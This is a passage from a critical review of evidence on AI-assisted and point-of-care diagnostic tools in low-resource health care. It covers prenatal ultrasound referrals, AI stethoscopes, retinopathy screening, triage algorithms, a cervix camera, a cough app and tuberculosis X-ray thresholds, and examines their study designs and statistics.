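*Factors influencing referrals for ultrasound-diagnosed complications during prenatal care* (Franklin, Mirza and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 700 of the 2,233 women whom the clinics had referred. More than 90% of those interviewed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Zambia had attended their referral, compared with 52% in Guatemala and 55% in Pakistan. Attendance also varied with the ultrasound finding.

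| Finding on the clinic scan | Women interviewed | Attended the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Twins or more | 88 | 93% |
| Too much amniotic fluid | 83 | 93% |
| Placenta praevia | 41 | 78% |
| Abnormal position of the baby | 238 | 70% |
| Poor growth | 191 | 58% |
| Too little amniotic fluid | 57 | 54% |

Women may have attended referrals for twins more often than for poor growth because twins are easy to explain to a mother, who can see them on the screen, while "your baby is small" may sound less urgent. The pattern could also come from differences between countries. If clinics in Guatemala and Pakistan, where attendance was low, diagnosed poor growth more often, attendance for that finding would be low regardless of how urgent it seemed to the women.

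Among the 190 women who did not complete the referral, 135 never set out. They most often gave the cost as the reason (45%), followed by the disapproval of the baby's father (20%), transport and distance. Another 54 tried to complete it but failed. Some reached the hospital, but staff told them to come back later or ignored them, or they couldn't find the right department. If a register recorded only "did not attend", the hospital's failure to see these women would look like their decision not to go.

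Women who completed the referral were more likely than those who didn't to recall that the clinic had told them whom to see (88% against 66%) and that the hospital was expecting them (69% against 56%). Referral cards made no visible difference because almost everyone had one. Franklin and colleagues conclude that better communication increases attendance. That is plausible, but the interviews took place about six weeks after the birth, and a woman who has met the hospital sonographer will remember the name more easily than one who never went. Giving women this information is so easy that a programme needn't wait for stronger evidence.

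Referred women also had to reach the hospital twice. Swanson and colleagues report that a hospital sonographer or doctor first had to confirm the clinic's finding, and staff then told the woman to return around the time of the birth. If 71% of women make the first journey and 71% of those make the second, about half give birth in the hospital. In Zambia, the hospital sonographer saw referred women directly, which could save them a day of queueing, but the sonographer could offer only the confirmatory scan. One hospital sonographer complained that other departments were less responsive or said they had no beds. Eight of the 38 clinic staff interviewed said the hospital was not attentive to the patients they sent.

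The Kenyan team found a low-tech remedy for part of the problem. If a baby was lying sideways, staff wrote the date of the woman's next scan in a black book, with a phone number for her, a relative, a neighbour or a community health worker. They called that number if she missed the scan.

These obstacles matter for AI devices because the software can interpret a scan but can't pay for transport or find a hospital bed. The First Look staff appear to have interpreted scans reasonably well after two weeks' training and 12 weeks of supervision. A cheaper device that is easier to use might still do better if community health workers used it to reach women who never come to a clinic, but those women are likely to live furthest from the hospital and have the most difficulty completing a referral.

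*Effect of a labor triage checklist and ultrasound on obstetric referral*, a smaller Ugandan study, addressed some of the obstacles. Three health centres introduced a checklist for women in labour, then added ultrasound, fuel money and free communication with the hospital. Referral for the conditions covered by the checklist rose from 7.8% to 48.4%. Staff referred more women who needed it, but also more who didn't, and specificity and positive predictive value fell. Whether the additional correct referrals justify the unnecessary ones depends on the referral threshold. The study also can't separate the effect of the scan from that of the fuel money.

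### Nurse-midwives in Kilifi

In *Routine antenatal ultrasound by nurse-midwives in rural Kenya*, Hanson, Nyaga and colleagues (2025) report what they call a pragmatic trial, though they did not assign clinics at random. They worked with local health authorities to choose 14 clinics in Kilifi County to receive ultrasound and 14 for comparison, using criteria such as electricity and mobile coverage. Thirty-two nurse-midwives took a three-week course and used handheld Philips probes without AI. Radiologists checked the stored images remotely. The Philips Foundation paid for the study, and two authors worked for Philips or the foundation.

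Over nine months, the nurse-midwives scanned 2,799 women. The share of interviewed women who had had a scan in pregnancy rose from 19.2% to 50.4% at the clinics with ultrasound, and from 16.1% to 24.1% at the others. The rise was 23.2 percentage points larger at the ultrasound clinics. The paper's abstract wrongly gives their starting figure, 19.2%, as the comparison clinics' figure. The published confidence interval of 21.9 to 24.5 points is implausibly narrow. With about 500 interviews in each group at each stage, a simple calculation gives roughly 16 to 31 points, before allowing for similarities among women at the same clinic.

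The share of women making at least four antenatal visits also grew faster at the ultrasound clinics. Some of the growth was recovery from a nurses' strike that closed many facilities from December 2020 to February 2021, early in the period covered by the visit records. If the strike affected the ultrasound clinics more, a larger recovery could explain some of their faster growth.

Hanson and colleagues showed that nurse-midwives can bring scans to many more women, as the First Look trial had also shown. They did not measure referrals, complications or deaths, so it remains unknown whether the scans changed the women's care or health.

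At half of the clinics, community health volunteers used a phone app to register pregnancies and send women to the clinic for antenatal care and a scan. The volunteers did not do the scans themselves. This role suits their training and addresses the step before detection, when women are missed because they never come to the clinic.

### Scanned and unscanned women in Ethiopia

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven point-of-care ultrasound (AI-POCUS) on antenatal care* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. The study followed 706 women in North Shewa, part of Ethiopia's conflict-affected Amhara region. During antenatal care, midwives or nurses scanned 108 of them with a portable device whose software identifies the baby's position, assesses the amniotic fluid, measures the head and suggests a diagnosis. The other 598 did not have an AI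 scan.

Eighty-three percent of the scanned women (90 of 108) made at least four antenatal visits, compared with 51% of the others (306 of 598), so the share was 1.6 times as high before adjustment. Tian and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.92 (95% confidence interval 2.86 to 8.47) after adjusting for age, occupation, residence and other factors. They write that scanned women were 4.92 times more likely to make four visits, which confuses odds with probability.

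The larger problem is that nobody assigned the scans at random. Scanned women were more likely to live in towns (38% against 21%) and to have paid work (30% against 14%), and less likely to be 35 or older. Something other than the scan, such as a short walk to the clinic, may make a woman more likely both to have a scan and to attend (confounding). Adjustment can account only for factors the researchers recorded, which did not include the distance to the clinic or which clinic a woman used. Adjusting for the recorded factors hardly changed the odds ratio, which was 4.8 before adjustment.

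More frequent attendance can also make a scan more likely, because the scans took place during antenatal visits. Suppose that 500 women make two visits each, another 500 make five, and every visit carries a 5% chance of a scan that has no effect. About 49 of the women with two visits would be scanned, compared with 113 of those with five. Women with five visits would then make up 70% of scanned women but only 46% of unscanned women, an odds ratio of about 2.7, so the scan would appear to encourage attendance even though it had no effect.

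The timing of the scans adds to the doubt. Forty-four of the 108 women were scanned after 28 weeks, when many had presumably already made several visits that the scan couldn't have caused. A fairer analysis would count only the visits after each scan, and compare each scanned woman with an unscanned woman who attended the clinic at the same stage of pregnancy.

Health outcomes did not differ significantly, but the numbers were too small to show much.

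| Outcome | Scanned (108) | Not scanned (598) | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications for the mother at delivery | 11 | 45 | 1.62 (0.76 to 3.44) |
| Complications for the baby | 3 | 25 | 0.97 (0.29 to 3.26) |
| Stillbirth or early newborn death | 2 | 3 | 0.90 (0.14 to 5.69) |

The last row is consistent with scanning either preventing most deaths or increasing them more than fivefold. Tian and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the scans improved newborn outcomes "to some extent". They also write that they included women who delivered at primary health care facilities. If so, the study would have missed any woman whose scan led her to give birth in a hospital, along with any benefit she got from the scan.

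The midwives and nurses referred all 12 women whose device findings were abnormal and only two of the 96 whose findings were normal. This shows that they acted on the results, at least in a small group under monthly supervision. Nobody checked the findings against a better scan, so the study can't establish whether the referrals were correct. Tian and colleagues also don't report how many of the 14 referred women reached a hospital.

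Twelve of the 14 referrals followed scans between 14 and 28 weeks. It would help to know how many of the 12 abnormal findings concerned the baby's position, which often changes later.

### The registered Ethiopian trial

The same university, Tsinghua in Beijing, has registered a randomised trial. According to MedPath's *AI-POCUS for Maternal and Neonatal Health in Ethiopia*, the trial will assign groups of women to BabyChecker, to a Chinese AI ultrasound device or to standard antenatal care without ultrasound. MedPath listed the trial as not yet recruiting in November 2025.

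The plan's secondary outcomes include referral completion and the detection of high-risk pregnancies, which could not be compared in the preprint. The trial is too small for its primary outcomes. The target is 1,059 women, about 353 in each group. At Ethiopia's maternal mortality of 195 per 100,000 births, about two women would die in the entire trial. Stillbirths and newborn deaths in the first week are more common, perhaps 16 in a group of 353. Even if a device halved them, the trial would have less than a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.

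According to its registry entry, the trial excludes women who don't complete antenatal care within the specified time, although completing four or eight visits is one of its outcomes. If the researchers apply this rule after assigning the women to groups, they will exclude those for whom the programme failed. The trial also compares both devices with no ultrasound, so a good result would support scanning with AI in places that have no ultrasound, but it wouldn't show whether a nurse with two weeks of training does better with the AI than with an ordinary probe alone.

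### AI stethoscopes in Nigeria

A randomised trial in Nigeria offers stronger evidence that an AI device can help find cases. The trial screened for weak pumping of the heart, a sign of peripartum cardiomyopathy, which is a form of heart failure that arises around childbirth. *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments* (Adedinsewo, Onietan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the disease occurs in about one in 96 live births in northern Nigeria, with a death rate after diagnosis of around 50%. Doctors often recognise it late because its symptoms, such as breathlessness and swollen legs, are also common in normal pregnancy.

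MDedge's *Can AI Improve Cardiomyopathy Detection in Pregnant Women?* summarises a trial that randomly assigned 1,232 pregnant or recently delivered women to usual care or to AI screening. The screening used AI software to interpret recordings from a digital stethoscope and a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart, confirmed the cases. The AI stethoscope detected weak pumping in 4.1% of the women, compared with 2.0% under usual care (P = 0.032). The AI reading of the 12-lead tracing detected it in 3.4%, a difference from usual care that could be due to chance.

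If the groups were about equal in size, the doubling amounts to roughly 25 women in one group and 12 in the other. Adedinsewo and colleagues express it as one extra case for every 47 women screened. That figure doesn't include false alarms. To plan its workload, a hospital needs to know how many echocardiograms it must do for each case found, and how many cases the stethoscope misses. It also matters how many women in each group had an echocardiogram, because a team that examines more hearts will find more weak ones even if the stethoscope contributes nothing.

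The trial took place at six teaching hospitals, which had 27 cardiologists in total. Some sites trained female nurses or hired female research assistants to make the recordings, because many women would not undress in front of a man. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that community health workers, midwives or traditional birth attendants could use the stethoscope in women's homes. This might well be feasible, since the stethoscope runs on a battery and gives an immediate result. Confirming a positive result would be harder, because many Nigerian hospitals have no cardiologist, and even at the trial's hospitals power cuts often forced staff to reschedule echocardiograms. The team proposes using a portable heart scanner with AI guidance for those who test positive, but a woman in a village would then depend on two AI devices in succession.

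The detection figures do not show whether women lived longer or recovered better. Two-thirds of the women joined in the last third of pregnancy or after the birth, which left less time to follow them, and paper records and the lack of a national death register made outcomes hard to trace. The additional cases could also be milder than those doctors recognise without help, in which case treatment would benefit these women less. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, several of the trial's authors have a financial interest in the AI technology. These limitations do not invalidate the doubling in detection, but an independent trial that counted deaths in ordinary clinics would be more useful than repeating the trial at teaching hospitals.

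### Immediate results for eye patients in Rwanda

RAIDERS, a Rwandan trial of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, measured completed referrals directly. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness if not treated in time. The trial used a clinic camera, not a pocket device. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for this disease, reports that the team screened 827 people with diabetes and that the AI flagged 275 for referral.

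In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the 275 patients to hear their result immediately, with a colour-coded report, or to wait three to five days for a human grader and then receive it by text message and phone. Within 12 months, 51.5% of those who heard immediately (about 70 of 136) had attended the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% of those who waited (about 55 of 139).

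The AI decided who was eligible in both groups, so the trial tested the speed of the result, not its accuracy. A trained grader sitting next to the camera could have given the same advantage. The finding is still useful for pocket devices because it supports giving patients a result before they leave rather than uploading their scans for an expert to read later. The evidence is modest, with a P value of 0.048 and a confidence interval for the odds ratio that starts at 1.00. Almost half of the people who got an immediate result still didn't attend within a year.

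Attendance does not show that a referral was correct, because a patient whom the AI flagged wrongly still counts as a success if she attends. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the protocol for a trial of 2,364 people, avoids this problem by counting attendance only among people who truly have disease that needs a referral. The trial compares an immediate AI result and counselling with a phone call after the usual two to four weeks.

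Leigh and colleagues combined RAIDERS with five other studies and found that patients were 1.9 times as likely to attend a referral appointment after AI screening, but the studies differ so much that this average means little. In an American trial of young people with diabetes, 16 of the 25 patients flagged by the AI attended (64%), compared with 18 of the 83 in the comparison group (22%), all of whom the clinic referred without testing them first. The AI did not get more people to an eye doctor, though it may have sent the ones who needed to go, which would be a real gain. In other studies, AI screening was combined with reminder messages or a call to book the appointment. Patient navigators in Goa give similar help, and a clinic could offer it without AI.

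### Triage tools that follow rules

Some phone and tablet tools use symptoms and measurements entered by the worker, rather than images, to advise her whether to treat or refer the patient. A rule-based version follows a decision tree written by experts. The worker might enter whether a child has a cough, then the child's breathing rate, then her blood oxygen level, with each answer determining the next question. The same answers always produce the same advice, and a supervisor who disagrees with it can find the rule responsible. This makes the advice much easier to audit than a gestational age estimated from a blind sweep. But careless answers can make the advice wrong, just as a careless sweep can make the gestational age wrong. For example, a worker might enter "breathing normally" without counting breaths.

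ePOCT+ is a tool of this kind for sick children under 15. It combines an algorithm on a tablet with a finger-clip oxygen meter and blood tests for anaemia and for C-reactive protein, which rises in serious infection. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian health centres and dispensaries to ePOCT+ with regular mentoring or to usual care. The users were the facilities' own health care providers, not community health workers. The trial covered more than 44,000 consultations.

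| Outcome | ePOCT+ | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed at the first visit | 23.2% | 70.1% |
| Severe diagnosis | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Referred to hospital | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Admitted by day 7, of those referred and followed up | 25 of 149 | 29 of 143 |
| Not better by day 7, or an unplanned admission | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Died by day 7 | 9 of 14,396 | 11 of 14,363 |

The large fall in antibiotic prescribing matters because needless prescriptions help bacteria become resistant. Children's health did not improve, but Tan and colleagues designed the trial to show that it would not get worse. They had decided in advance to accept a relative increase in treatment failure of less than 30%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 10%. There were too few deaths (twenty) to compare mortality between the groups.

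The evidence on referral is less clear. Staff using ePOCT+ diagnosed severe illness 582 times but referred only 194 children, so at least two-thirds of the children with a severe diagnosis were not referred, at least on the first day. Severe diagnoses also far outnumbered referrals in usual care. Some clinics may have treated the children themselves, and some families may have refused referral. Of the referred children whom the team followed up, about five in six were not admitted to hospital within a week. Either the hospital examined them and sent them home, which would mean many referrals were unnecessary, or they never arrived. These two explanations call for opposite remedies, but the number of admissions doesn't show which is correct.

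The figures in the table also cover only consultations in which staff followed the study procedures. In the ePOCT+ facilities, staff managed nearly a quarter of patients without the tool. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the pessimistic assumption that every patient managed outside the procedures received an antibiotic. The difference between the groups fell from 46 to 34 percentage points, which is still large.

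Direct observation supports a figure between the two. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a systematic review, summarises a study in which researchers watched 225 consultations in each group for children under five. Staff prescribed antibiotics in 37% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 76% in usual care. Even with on-screen prompts and an observer in the room, staff using ePOCT+ checked only 46% of 14 important symptoms and signs, compared with 26% in usual care. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, which also reports the observation study, notes that many signs were missed at least as often with the tool as without it.

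An earlier version of the tool, e-POCT, had better health results. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports a randomised trial in 3,739 children with fever in Dar es Salaam, in which 43% fewer children failed to recover by day 7 with e-POCT than with another electronic algorithm. The later trial is the better guide to what a health ministry could expect, because it compared a tool with usual care in ordinary facilities, whereas the e-POCT trial compared two tools under closer research control.

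### Triage tools that use a language model

A tool built on a language model reads the clinician's notes and comments on them. It can respond to situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may also answer the same case differently on another day, and a supervisor can't trace a mistake to a rule. A trial also tests one version of the model, which the developer may have since replaced.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes two kinds of decision support used by Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda first built decision trees into its patient records, with reminders for some common conditions, but they couldn't cover the variety of patients its clinicians saw in a day. In February 2024, it introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit when the clinician asked. Penda's quality team saw some improvements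 in care after clinicians received this feedback, and Penda introduced a second version in January 2025.

The users are licensed clinical officers, who can recognise many bad suggestions. But if a tool gives advice only on request, a clinician who is wrong but confident has no reason to ask, and may not get a second opinion when it is most needed. Commenting on every visit would solve that but would expose clinicians to more wrong advice, which the nurses in the earlier experiment often accepted.

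Research on language models with community health workers has concentrated on whether and how the workers use them. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers health workers' questions and can involve human experts. Researchers studied what influenced how 35 community health workers in India interacted with it. A study of that size and kind can show which questions workers ask and whether they trust the replies. Measuring correct or completed referrals would require a different study, in which someone examined the patients or followed them to the hospital. Miller's mapping includes only one programme with a randomised trial of its AI.

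## Devices observed in routine screening programmes

Most health programmes that adopt a device never run a trial of it. They train staff, start screening and keep records, which researchers may analyse afterwards. Without a comparison group, these records can't show whether the device helped patients, but they do reveal everyday problems such as unusable photographs and overloaded laboratories. Trials tend to hide these problems because they use extra staff and selected clinics.

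### A cervix camera in Bangladesh and Uganda

*Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* (Koot, Kabukye and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 midwives used a cervix camera called SAKHI Manipal in 1,183 examinations, 1,047 of them in Uganda. The women had tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection that causes nearly all cervical cancers. To decide who needs treatment, a midwife inserts a speculum, dabs the cervix with acetic acid and looks for patches that turn white, which may be precancerous. The camera is an adapted phone that works offline and photographs the cervix before and after the acid is applied. A red light means the woman needs further examination, and a green light means the software found no abnormality.

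Developers at Manipal Academy of Higher Education in India trained the model on 102 pictures that a single expert had labelled. Its laboratory accuracy was 98% in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a collection and tests it on the rest. The test pictures therefore came from the same small collection as the training pictures.

In the field, six gynaecologists assessed a sample of the midwives' pictures. They saw an abnormality in 32 (13%) of the 248 pictures used to calculate the midwives' accuracy. The table shows how much each result changed the probability of an abnormality from that 13%.

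| What is known about the woman | Chance that the gynaecologists saw an abnormality |
|---|---|
| Only that she has HPV | 13% |
| The device showed red | 20% |
| The device showed green | 9% |
| The midwife saw an abnormality | 31% |
| The midwife saw none | 7% |

The device's positive predictive value was 19.7% and its negative predictive value was 91.3%. Koot and colleagues attribute the high negative predictive value to cautious calibration, but the rarity of abnormalities explains most of it, since a device that showed green to every woman would have been right 87% of the time. If the device's percentages refer to the same 248 pictures, it found about 19 of the 32 abnormalities and raised about 76 false alarms. The midwives found 20 and raised 45. Cautious calibration should reduce missed cases while raising more false alarms, but the device apparently missed about as many cases as the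 midwives.

Some of those false alarms may have been useful, because the developers meant the red light to flag chronic infections and polyps as well as precancer. But blood and mucus also triggered it. The figures measure agreement with gynaecologists who judged photographs rather than tissue samples.

The midwives detected a smaller share of abnormalities in the clinic than on a computer screen. Before the project, trained health workers detected 28 of 35 (80%) in stored pictures, compared with 20 of 32 (62.5%) during it. The paper describes the combined change in sensitivity and specificity as slight, but sensitivity alone fell by 17.5 percentage points. With so few cases, that fall could be due to chance.

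### Lights for unusable pictures

Before storing a picture, the phone prompts the user to confirm that the cervix is centred and that the squamocolumnar junction, where precancer usually starts, is fully visible. The software has no image-quality check of its own. The gynaecologists and developers rejected 38 of 285 sampled pictures. Some were blurred, dark or full of mucus, and in others the position of the speculum or camera hid the junction. The device had still given a result for all 38, with a red light for 20 and a green light for 18.

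A programme that relied on the light would have sent those 18 women home on the basis of pictures that experts considered unusable. The accuracy figures above exclude the rejected pictures, so they probably overstate the device's performance.

The experts rejected 2 of 77 pictures from Bangladesh (2.6%) and 36 of 206 from Uganda (17.5%). One passage of the paper presents these figures as the prevalence of HPV, but the counts add up to the 38 rejected pictures. Koot and colleagues attribute Uganda's higher rate to weaker preparation and supervision, and report that the rejection rate fell after further training. Their explanation is plausible, because an experienced doctor was always nearby in Bangladesh, while the gynaecologist in Uganda was often available only by telephone. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of training from that of supervision. The difference matters to programmes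 because they can add a day's training once but have to pay for supervision every month.

Midwives found it hard to hold the speculum, keep the phone steady and zoom at the same time, so in most clinics an assistant operated the phone. The paper concludes that routine use of the device won't increase the workload, which is hard to reconcile with the use of an assistant. It also gives the assistant's pay as one reason why screening cost more in Uganda (about $20 per woman) than in Bangladesh (less than $6).

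Koot and colleagues suggest adding an orange light that would force the user to retake a poor picture. This would catch dark or blurred images, but the device would also have to recognise the junction, or it would still accept a sharp picture of the wrong part of the cervix.

### Safeguards that cost time

The project had good protection against automation bias. The software required an independent first reading, and the midwife's finding decided each woman's care because neither country had registered the device for medical use. The 18 green lights on unusable pictures therefore did not decide anyone's care.

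The midwife and the device disagreed in 54 of 252 assessments (21%). When the device showed a red light but the midwives had seen nothing wrong, they often discussed the case with a supervisor. Nobody counted these consultations because the supervising doctor was often in the room, so it is unclear how many results they changed. The midwives missed 12 abnormalities, and the consultations could catch only the ones that the device had flagged.

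Protecting women's privacy slowed second opinions. The developers had disabled the phone's SIM card and Wi-Fi to keep pictures from leaking. To consult a remote gynaecologist, staff had to connect the phone to a computer by cable and send the pictures in an encrypted message while the woman waited. Some clinics lacked the electricity or internet for this, so someone had to travel to an office, and the second opinion came late in three or four cases. Uganda had both the worse pictures and the greater need for remote advice. The researchers propose a password-protected connection for future versions, which would reduce the delay while preserving some privacy.

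The phone deleted the photographs if more than 30 minutes passed between those taken before and after the acid was applied, which left three procedures incomplete.

The longest delay came at the beginning, when problems with funding and import held up the camera devices after HPV testing had started. The project postponed the examination of HPV-positive women until the devices arrived, even though the camera's result would not determine their treatment. A programme can avoid this delay by starting the ordinary examination on time and adding the device when it is ready.

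### A cough app in Andhra Pradesh

Swaasa, an app from Salcit Technologies in Hyderabad, calculates a person's risk of tuberculosis from the sound of their cough and their answers about symptoms. *Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis* (Nammi, Sripada and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use in an Indian programme, in which ASHAs, who are community health workers, and auxiliary nurse midwives took it from house to house for six weeks in early 2026. Salcit's field staff accompanied them and its employees co-wrote the paper, so this was not quite routine use or an independent evaluation.

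The workers screened 7,879 adults, most of them 50 or older. The app classified 780 as being at medium or high risk. According to the paper, all 780 then had a molecular test for tuberculosis, and 11 had the disease. About 70 of every 71 referrals were therefore false alarms. Nammi and colleagues acknowledge that these false alarms are a substantial burden on patients and laboratories.

Of the 780 people tested, 23 had symptoms, and seven of those had tuberculosis. Testing the other 757 found four more cases. Those four are the best argument for the app, because a worker who asked only about symptoms would have missed them. But if 0.3% of adults in the area had undetected tuberculosis, 757 people chosen at random would also include about two cases. The programme did not test a randomly chosen group for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the cough analysis added.

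The programme did not systematically test the 7,099 people whom the app cleared. Salcit's validation studies put the app's sensitivity for tuberculosis at 80% and its specificity at 65%. At that specificity, it should have flagged about 2,750 people, but it flagged 780. Villagers may have had healthier coughs than the people in those studies. Alternatively, the programme may have used a stricter threshold, which the app allows, in which case sensitivity was probably below 80%. If scores in people with and without tuberculosis follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to flag only 10% of people, as the app did here, would find about half of the cases.

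Nammi and colleagues compare their results with earlier screening at the same two health centres, which found 24 cases in 1,791 tests (1.3%). With the app, 1.4% of tests were positive. This similarity is difficult to interpret because the earlier tests included outpatients who had come to a clinic.

The app also screens for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. Of the people it rated as high risk, 160 had a breathing test, and 151 of those had abnormal results. The paper presents this as support for the app's accuracy. But people rated as low risk did not have the test. In a population of this age, many of them might also have had abnormal results, especially as the test often showed a restrictive pattern, in which the lungs hold less air, rather than the obstruction typical of COPD.

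Tuberculosis screening should not spread the disease. According to CNA, some people coughed directly in front of the workers, who had masks. Nammi, the district tuberculosis officer who oversaw the pilot, told CNA that some workers disliked having people who might be infected cough near their personal phones, and that a larger programme might need separate devices. The paper's case count does not measure this risk.

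There appears to be no published accuracy study of Swaasa by researchers independent of Salcit. *Development and clinical validation of Swaasa AI platform for screening and prioritization* (Yellapu, Rudraraju et al., 2023), the main validation study for tuberculosis, lists Salcit's chief executive as an author. He told CNA that the company had spoken to every state government in India but had not yet secured a statewide rollout. An independent test of the app on a random sample of villagers, including those it clears, would give those governments more useful evidence than another deployment of this kind.

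### Weighing babies by video

ASHAs use the Shishu Maapan app to estimate the weight, length and head size of babies up to 42 days old from a video of about 30 seconds. Its developer, Wadhwani AI, told CNA that it had trained the model on data from more than 30,000 infants and that the app tolerates imperfect light and movement. Wadhwani AI has handed the app over to the local administration in Daman, where ASHAs use it on home visits. No independent study of its accuracy there appears to have been published. ETV Bharat's *Andhra Pradesh Pilots AI-Powered App To Measure Newborn Health Parameters* (2026) reports that the Andhra Pradesh government is collecting videos of 1,000 newborns to assess the app before deciding on a wider rollout.

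An average error would not show whether an app misreads weight consistently or differently from visit to visit, and these errors have different effects. An app that always reads 150 g too high would still show correctly whether a baby was gaining weight, but it would record a 2.4 kg baby as 2.55 kg, above the 2.5 kg limit for low birth weight. An ASHA who relied on that reading might not give the mother the extra advice on feeding. An app that read 150 g too high on one visit and 150 g too low on the next could make a healthy baby appear to lose weight. The pilot should therefore film some babies repeatedly and report the results separately for small babies.

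A worker with a scale can check the app's estimate of a baby's weight herself, unlike a gestational age from a blind sweep. According to ETV Bharat, the app is meant to remove the need for conventional equipment. If it does, nobody in the village will be able to tell when the app is wrong. A supervisor who carried a scale and weighed every twentieth baby could compare its reading with the app's estimate on the spot, without an expert or a network connection.

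### Patient navigators in Goa

In Goa's government hospitals, Qure.ai has tried to fix the steps that follow an alert from its X-ray software. Doctors learn what an AI flag means and where to refer the patient, and the patient navigators described earlier then follow up with each flagged person. Sagar Sen, a senior vice-president of the company, told CNA that patients may have to travel around 40 kilometres for specialist care. He also said earlier deployments had taught Qure.ai that more findings just create another bottleneck if the health system can't deal with them.

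There is little evidence that navigators help. The reported reduction in time from weeks to days was estimated by one chest physician, Govind Desai, who uses the system. He also said that X-rays sent from smaller centres to larger hospitals used to take seven to ten days to come back, so presumably some of the saving comes from the software's immediate reading and some from the navigator. A hospital could separate the two effects by randomly assigning navigators to half of its flagged patients and recording how many in each half completed their scans.

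Navigators can't help a patient if the software misses their lung nodule. Qure.ai reports that X-ray vans in the Philippines found 8,700 tuberculosis cases, but this figure doesn't include missed cases or the number of people screened.

### Choosing a tuberculosis threshold in Manila

Programmes that use CAD for tuberculosis must choose the score that triggers a sputum test. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the best threshold for a clinic may be wrong for community screening, where the disease is less common. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, part of the guidance that first recommended CAD in 2021, reports that typically under 5% of people screened have tuberculosis, compared with 10% to 20% of patients who come to a clinic with symptoms. WHO has since assessed newer products and found that six met its standard, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the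 computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO's recommendation covers people aged 15 and over, and anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment.

A programme that uses a WHO-approved product still has to work out its own threshold. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a WHO toolkit for doing this through a local study, which takes time and research skills that many programmes lack. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* found that early users had chosen thresholds in "diverse and unstructured" ways.

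*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used it in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, where a truck carried a digital X-ray machine between neighbourhoods. The staff included radiographers and radiologists, not community health workers.

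1. *Match current practice.* Before the software arrived, radiologists had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran the software, CAD4TB version 7, on the same 641 images and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have referred the same number of people. The team started at 25 in order to miss fewer cases.
2. *Check the laboratory's limit.* The laboratory could accept about 30 of these samples a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people, so the software could refer at most about 35%.
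3. *Adjust the number of referrals.* After two weeks, the software had referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%). The team raised the threshold to 28, which would have referred 29. With so few people, the excess could easily have been chance, but a backlog would have delayed results for people who often moved away.
4. *Look at the cases near the threshold.* Eight months later, the team compared the sputum results of people with different scores and raised the threshold to 32.

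The last step is the most informative. The table shows how many tests and confirmed cases there would have been at other thresholds during those eight months.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Extra tests per extra case, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 639 | 252 | |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 10 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

The manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60. In Tondo, this would have missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%), many of which could have been found with only about ten tests each. The paper's discussion section gives the loss as 15.5%, but in its table that figure covers only the step from 50 to 60. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed seven cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how else the laboratory could use those tests, since it also serves clinics whose patients may be more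 likely to have the disease.

The laboratory's capacity depended partly on funding. The charity bought two more testing machines and hired technicians during the project. A programme that treats this capacity as fixed will raise the threshold, even though it could sometimes buy a machine instead.

In a Nigerian programme, the threshold was too low for the laboratory to keep up. *Iterative evaluation of mobile computer-assisted digital chest x-ray screening for TB* reports that a threshold of 40 flagged 41% of people at the first eight screening events. Including some others referred for a cough, an average of 96 people a day needed a test, but the two machines on site could process 32 a day. More than a third of the samples had to go elsewhere or waited longer than the target of 48 hours, and 15% of the people referred couldn't cough up a sample.

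### When an update changes the scores

A threshold applies to only one version of the software, because manufacturers regularly retrain their models and the same X-ray can then get a very different score. *CAD4TB software updates* compared versions of the product used in Manila. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a competing product on 2,708 stored X-rays from a mobile screening programme in Viet Nam (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*).

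| Software | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, version 6 | 40 | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| CAD4TB, version 7 | 40 | 66.7% | 84.6% |
| CAD4TB, version 7 | 20 | 79.8% | 56.6% |
| Lunit, version 3.1 | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% |
| Lunit, version 3.9 | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% |
| Lunit, version 3.9 | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% |

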